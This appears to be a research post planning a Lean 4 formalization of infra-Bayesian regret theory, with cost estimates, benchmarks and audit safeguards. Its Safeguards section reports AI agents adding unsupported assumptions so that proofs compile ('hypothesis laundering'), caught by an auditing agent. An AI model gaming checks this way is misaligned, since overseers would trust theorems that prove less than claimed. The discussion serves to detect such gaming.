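A sequence of random variables is *exchangeable* if reordering finitely many of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. De Finetti's theorem states that an infinite exchangeable sequence has the same joint distribution as one generated by drawing a probability distribution at random and then drawing every term from it independently. In *Three Roads to de Finetti’s Theorem in Lean 4*, Freer (2026) proves this for all standard Borel spaces, assuming only that the variables are measurable and exchangeable. The Lean library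 contains three proofs, two of which cover only real-valued, square-integrable variables.

The announcement *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* (2026) describes a project with about 43,500 lines and 667 lemmas and theorems. The work took a little under three months, with extensive use of Claude and GPT models. A single proof would have been much shorter. The project's page, *Exchangeability*, lists 12 files for the default proof and 39 for the other two.

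The 30,000 lines on statistical learning theory in *AI4SLT* took about 500 hours of supervised work, or 60 lines an hour. People planned the proofs and divided them into lemmas, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the Lean code. In *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to build a larger library of about 80,700 lines and a thousand lemmas. It leads up to five main theorems on how estimators behave in large samples.

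DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* needs no measure theory, because all its probability distributions have finite support. In the protocol, two AI systems argue about the result of a randomized computation that consults a random oracle. The theorem states that the judge is likely to reach the correct verdict if the debater on the correct side follows the protocol, assuming that small changes in the oracle's probabilities have only a small effect on the computation. The Lean version counts only oracle queries as time and leaves out memory. The package description lists seven files but gives no line count.

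Aumann's agreement theorem is about two people who have the same prior $P$ and then learn different things. If their new probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ for an event $E$ are *common knowledge* (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then $q_1 = q_2$. For the proof, let $C$ be the smallest event that contains the true state and that both people would recognize whenever it occurred. Whatever the first person learns within $C$, their probability of $E$ is $q_1$, so averaging gives $P(E\mid C) = q_1$. The same argument for the second person gives $P(E\mid C) = q_2$.

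Harvard economist Scott Kominers and the startup Axiom Math formalized this theorem in 2026. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains the output of the company's system, AxiomProver, and a final version that people cleaned up. It also has a variant in which the two people only believe things with probability at least $p$. The repository's description doesn't give the number of lines or how long the work took.

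### An estimate

The libraries of Freer and of Wei and colleagues have about 65 to 80 lines per lemma, and the table assumes 70. The lemma counts are guesses based on the informal proofs and leave out the lower bounds on regret.

| Part | Lemmas | Lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite examples, laws, optimal policies, learnability | 30–50 | 2,100–3,500 |
| Planning in supra-MDPs | 15–35 | 1,000–2,500 |
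| UCB with imprecise arms | 15–30 | 1,000–2,100 |
| Credal sets, supra-POMDPs, predictors | 50–100 | 3,500–7,000 |
| General regret bound for finite classes | 40–80 | 2,800–5,600 |
| Regret in supra-MDPs and robust linear bandits | 100–220 | 7,000–15,400 |
| Total | 250–515 | 17,500–36,000 |

At 60 lines an hour, the whole project would take 300 to 600 hours, or two to four months of full-time work for one person who knows both Lean and the theory.

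This estimate could easily be too low. Wei and colleagues needed about 16,000 lines per main theorem, including the supporting theory. Shum (2026), in *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, an account of formalizing a probability textbook, remarks that an idea that is clear to a human reader can require thousands of lines. But the sets of actions and observations here are mostly finite, which removes many of the questions about measurability and integrability that arise in such libraries.

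### How well AI systems write Lean

AI systems improved quickly at proving given statements during 2026. On 1 June, the leading entry on Lean Eval's public *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* had solved 45 problems. On 23 November, Axiom Prover was in first place with 264. The set of problems changed between those dates, so the two numbers don't measure improvement directly. But the theorems listed under Axiom Prover's entry are hard and include a case of Pesin's entropy formula, a result about measure-preserving maps.

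The ranking measures only part of what an infra-Bayesian library needs. The test problems mostly use definitions that Mathlib already has, whereas somebody would first have to write the definitions for infra-Bayesianism. People also write the trusted statements, and a program checks that each solution proves the right one. Lean Eval states that it does not try to measure whether code is readable or reusable.

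Models score lower on a benchmark closer to regret bounds. Yang's *Formal-AVS* collects 60 theorems about confidence intervals that stay valid no matter how one decides when to stop sampling. The best general-purpose model proved 22 of them in a single attempt. Systems that can search Mathlib and retry should do better, but Vals AI's *Proof Bench*, which tests graduate-level proofs, reports that models often keep searching for a theorem that doesn't exist instead of changing their approach. This matters here because much of what an infra-Bayesian proof needs is not in Mathlib.

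The evidence on definitions comes from individual projects. In Shum's textbook project, an early Lean definition of variance compiled but did not require the mean to exist. Lean gives the integral of a non-integrable function the value 0, so the formula would have returned a number even when the mean did not exist. The AI agent also found a counterexample to a theorem in the textbook, which stated that a function is integrable on an interval if it is integrable on each of the two parts the interval is divided into. For the Riemann–Stieltjes integral, this is false without a further assumption.

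### Theorems that are true and useless

A checked proof is only as meaningful as its definitions. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show that the informal proof was correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in a 2026 paper cited in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026). An infra-regret bound also assumes that the true environment belongs to one of the agent's laws, and no Lean proof can establish this for an agent in the real world.

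Suppose someone wants a single type for crisp and fuzzy hypotheses. They require every set to consist of probability measures, as credal sets do, and to contain 0, as supracontributions do. Since 0 is not a probability measure, no set meets both requirements, and every class of such hypotheses is empty. With the earlier definition of `Learns`, every policy then learns the class (this and the other Lean code below are uncompiled):

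```lean
theorem learns_empty [IsEmpty I] (F : Filter Γ)
    (R : I → Γ → P → ℝ) (π : Γ → P) : Learns F R π :=
  fun i => isEmptyElim i
```

The assumption `IsEmpty I` means that there are no hypotheses, so there is nothing to check. Any regret bound for the class would also hold, whatever its rate.

A mistake in the formalization can also make regret zero. Discounted loss contains the factor $1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 1$ every policy has zero loss and zero regret. Learnability is about the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 from below, which is the filter `𝓝[<] 1` in Lean. Using `pure 1` instead gives the regret at 1 itself, so every family of policies learns every class, even the pair of HeavenHell environments that no agent can learn. A loss function that isn't measurable can have the same effect, because its integral is 0 in Lean.

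### Safeguards

The cheapest safeguard is to list the axioms behind each theorem, which would also have been the first thing to check in the OFUL development with its 12 axioms. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* makes this an automatic test for all 56 of its declarations. For the learnability theorem it would look like this:

```lean
/-- info: 'optimal_learns' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound] -/
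#guard_msgs in
#print axioms optimal_learns
```

The build fails if the list of axioms changes, for example because someone left a `sorry` in a lemma, but the list does not include the theorem's own assumptions. An AI agent that cannot prove the concentration step for UCB with imprecise arms could add an assumption that the best arm's score never falls below its guaranteed value. The rest of the proof is short algebra, so the theorem would compile and the list would still contain only the standard axioms.

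Wei and colleagues call this *hypothesis laundering*, or *definition drift* when the extra assumption is hidden in a definition. In their project, an auditing agent had to match every assumption to a passage in the source textbook, to something the passage implies, or to a specific requirement of Lean's encoding. For one theorem, other agents added several unsupported conditions, including a stronger requirement on the loss function. The code compiled, but the auditor found the conditions, and the final version does without them. The audit also checks that all the assumptions can hold at once, which would have exposed the contradiction in Faber's UCB entry. However, the same model played every role, so humans still need to review the statements.

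Wrong definitions are easiest to catch with theorems whose answers people already know. The first should be that ordinary reinforcement learning reappears when every set has one element:

```lean
theorem worstCase_singleton (μ : Env A O)
    (L : (ℕ → A × O) → ℝ) (π : Policy A O) :
    worstCase {μ} L π = ∫ h, L h ∂(law μ π) := by
  simp [worstCase]
```

A library that took the best case instead of the worst would pass this test, because the largest and smallest values in a one-element set are equal. Tests with two environments are therefore necessary. In the table, the bird always pulls lever 1, which fails with probability 0.1 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

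| Test | Correct answer | Answer after a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case chance that lever 1 fails in round 1 | 0.7 | 0.1, if the library takes the minimum |
| Worst-case chance of exactly one failure in two rounds | 0.42 | 0.5, if it mixes the environments round by round |
| The same, if nature wrongly gets a new choice each round | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| HeavenHell and its reverse | not learnable | learnable, if regret is always 0 |

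The value is 0.84 because nature can use 0.7 in the first round, then 0.1 after a failure and 0.7 after a success. The HeavenHell test also exposes any contradiction in the requirements on hypotheses, because nobody could construct the two laws if the requirements were contradictory.

Proving the same result in two ways gives another check. Freer's three proofs had to reach the same intermediate statement before a common final step. An infra-Bayesian library could define worst-case loss through both credal sets and functionals, and prove that the two definitions agree.

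### Whether to start now

One argument for waiting is that the theory is still changing. Its conventions and types of hypothesis differ between the 2020 posts and the newer sequence, so a library built on the wrong ones might need rewriting within a year or two.

The opposing argument is that formalizing helps to settle definitions and now takes less work than it used to. *AI4SLT* supports both claims. It exposed and resolved assumptions that standard textbooks leave implicit, and it describes well-designed collaboration with AI as a way to speed up large formalizations substantially. Revisions can also take little work. Lean's creator, de Moura, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on a project in which a new paper improved a constant from 12 to 11. After the number in the main theorem was changed, about 90 per cent of the thousands of lines still worked.

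Replacing credal sets with supracontributions changes the type that most of the library depends on, whereas changing a constant changes no types. *AI4SLT* and Shum formalized theories that were already in textbooks, so their experience shows that Lean can clarify settled definitions but is weaker evidence that it can settle new ones. Lean itself also changes. Axiom Math's repository guarantees compatibility only with Lean 4.28.0, while Lean Eval already supports 4.35.0 and a test version of 4.36.0.

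People also disagree about how much the formalization of Aumann's theorem taught anyone. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's system flagged an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. In the comments on Aaronson's *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a reader called the Lean proof provocative, and Aaronson asked what it added, since the need for a common prior was already well known. The reader answered that a common prior is stronger than necessary, and that if the two people have priors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, it is enough that $\mu_1(E\mid C) = \mu_2(E\mid C)$. But by the averaging argument, these two numbers are $q_1$ and $q_2$, so the weaker assumption is equivalent to the theorem's conclusion.

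For infra-Bayesianism, only the parts that depend on the choice between credal sets, supracontributions and infradistributions are worth delaying. The learnability theorem accepts any regret function with values between 0 and 1, and the UCB theorem needs only sets of reward distributions, so neither depends on how the general theory develops. Switching between losses and rewards would take a few conversion lemmas. The first three rows of the estimate total 4,000 to 8,000 lines, or 70 to 135 hours, so even rewriting all of them would take only a few weeks.

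### An order for the work

1. **Finite examples.** Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and the three-year tiger plan need only rational arithmetic. They fix the conventions and provide tests for everything that follows.
2. **Environments, policies and discounted loss.** All later statements refer to the distribution over destinies. This step includes the product formula for finite histories, which the continuity proof needs.
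3. **Worst-case loss and optimal policies.** Sets of environments enter here, so the tests with one and two environments belong here as well. A mistake found at this point affects little other code.
4. **Learnability.** The repaired proof is short and doesn't depend on the previous two steps, so a second person could write it at the same time. Applying it to laws, and proving that the HeavenHell pair is unlearnable, does require them.
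5. **Planning in supra-MDPs.** The contraction proof uses Banach's theorem and the worst-case loss from step 3. The tiger example checks the recursion, including the current loss that the published version omits.
6. **UCB with finitely many imprecise arms.** This would be the first infra-Bayesian regret bound. It can reuse the bandit library and needs concentration for only one arm.
7. **Credal sets as functionals, supra-POMDPs and predictors.** None of the earlier steps needs the duality between sets and functionals. Leaving it until now also gives the theory time to settle on a general kind of hypothesis.
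8. **The general regret bound for finite classes.** The market and the decision rule require several new definitions. Applying the result to finitely many arms allows a comparison with the UCB bound from step 6.
9. **Regret in supra-MDPs and robust linear bandits.** These come last because they build on step 8 and require the most missing mathematics.
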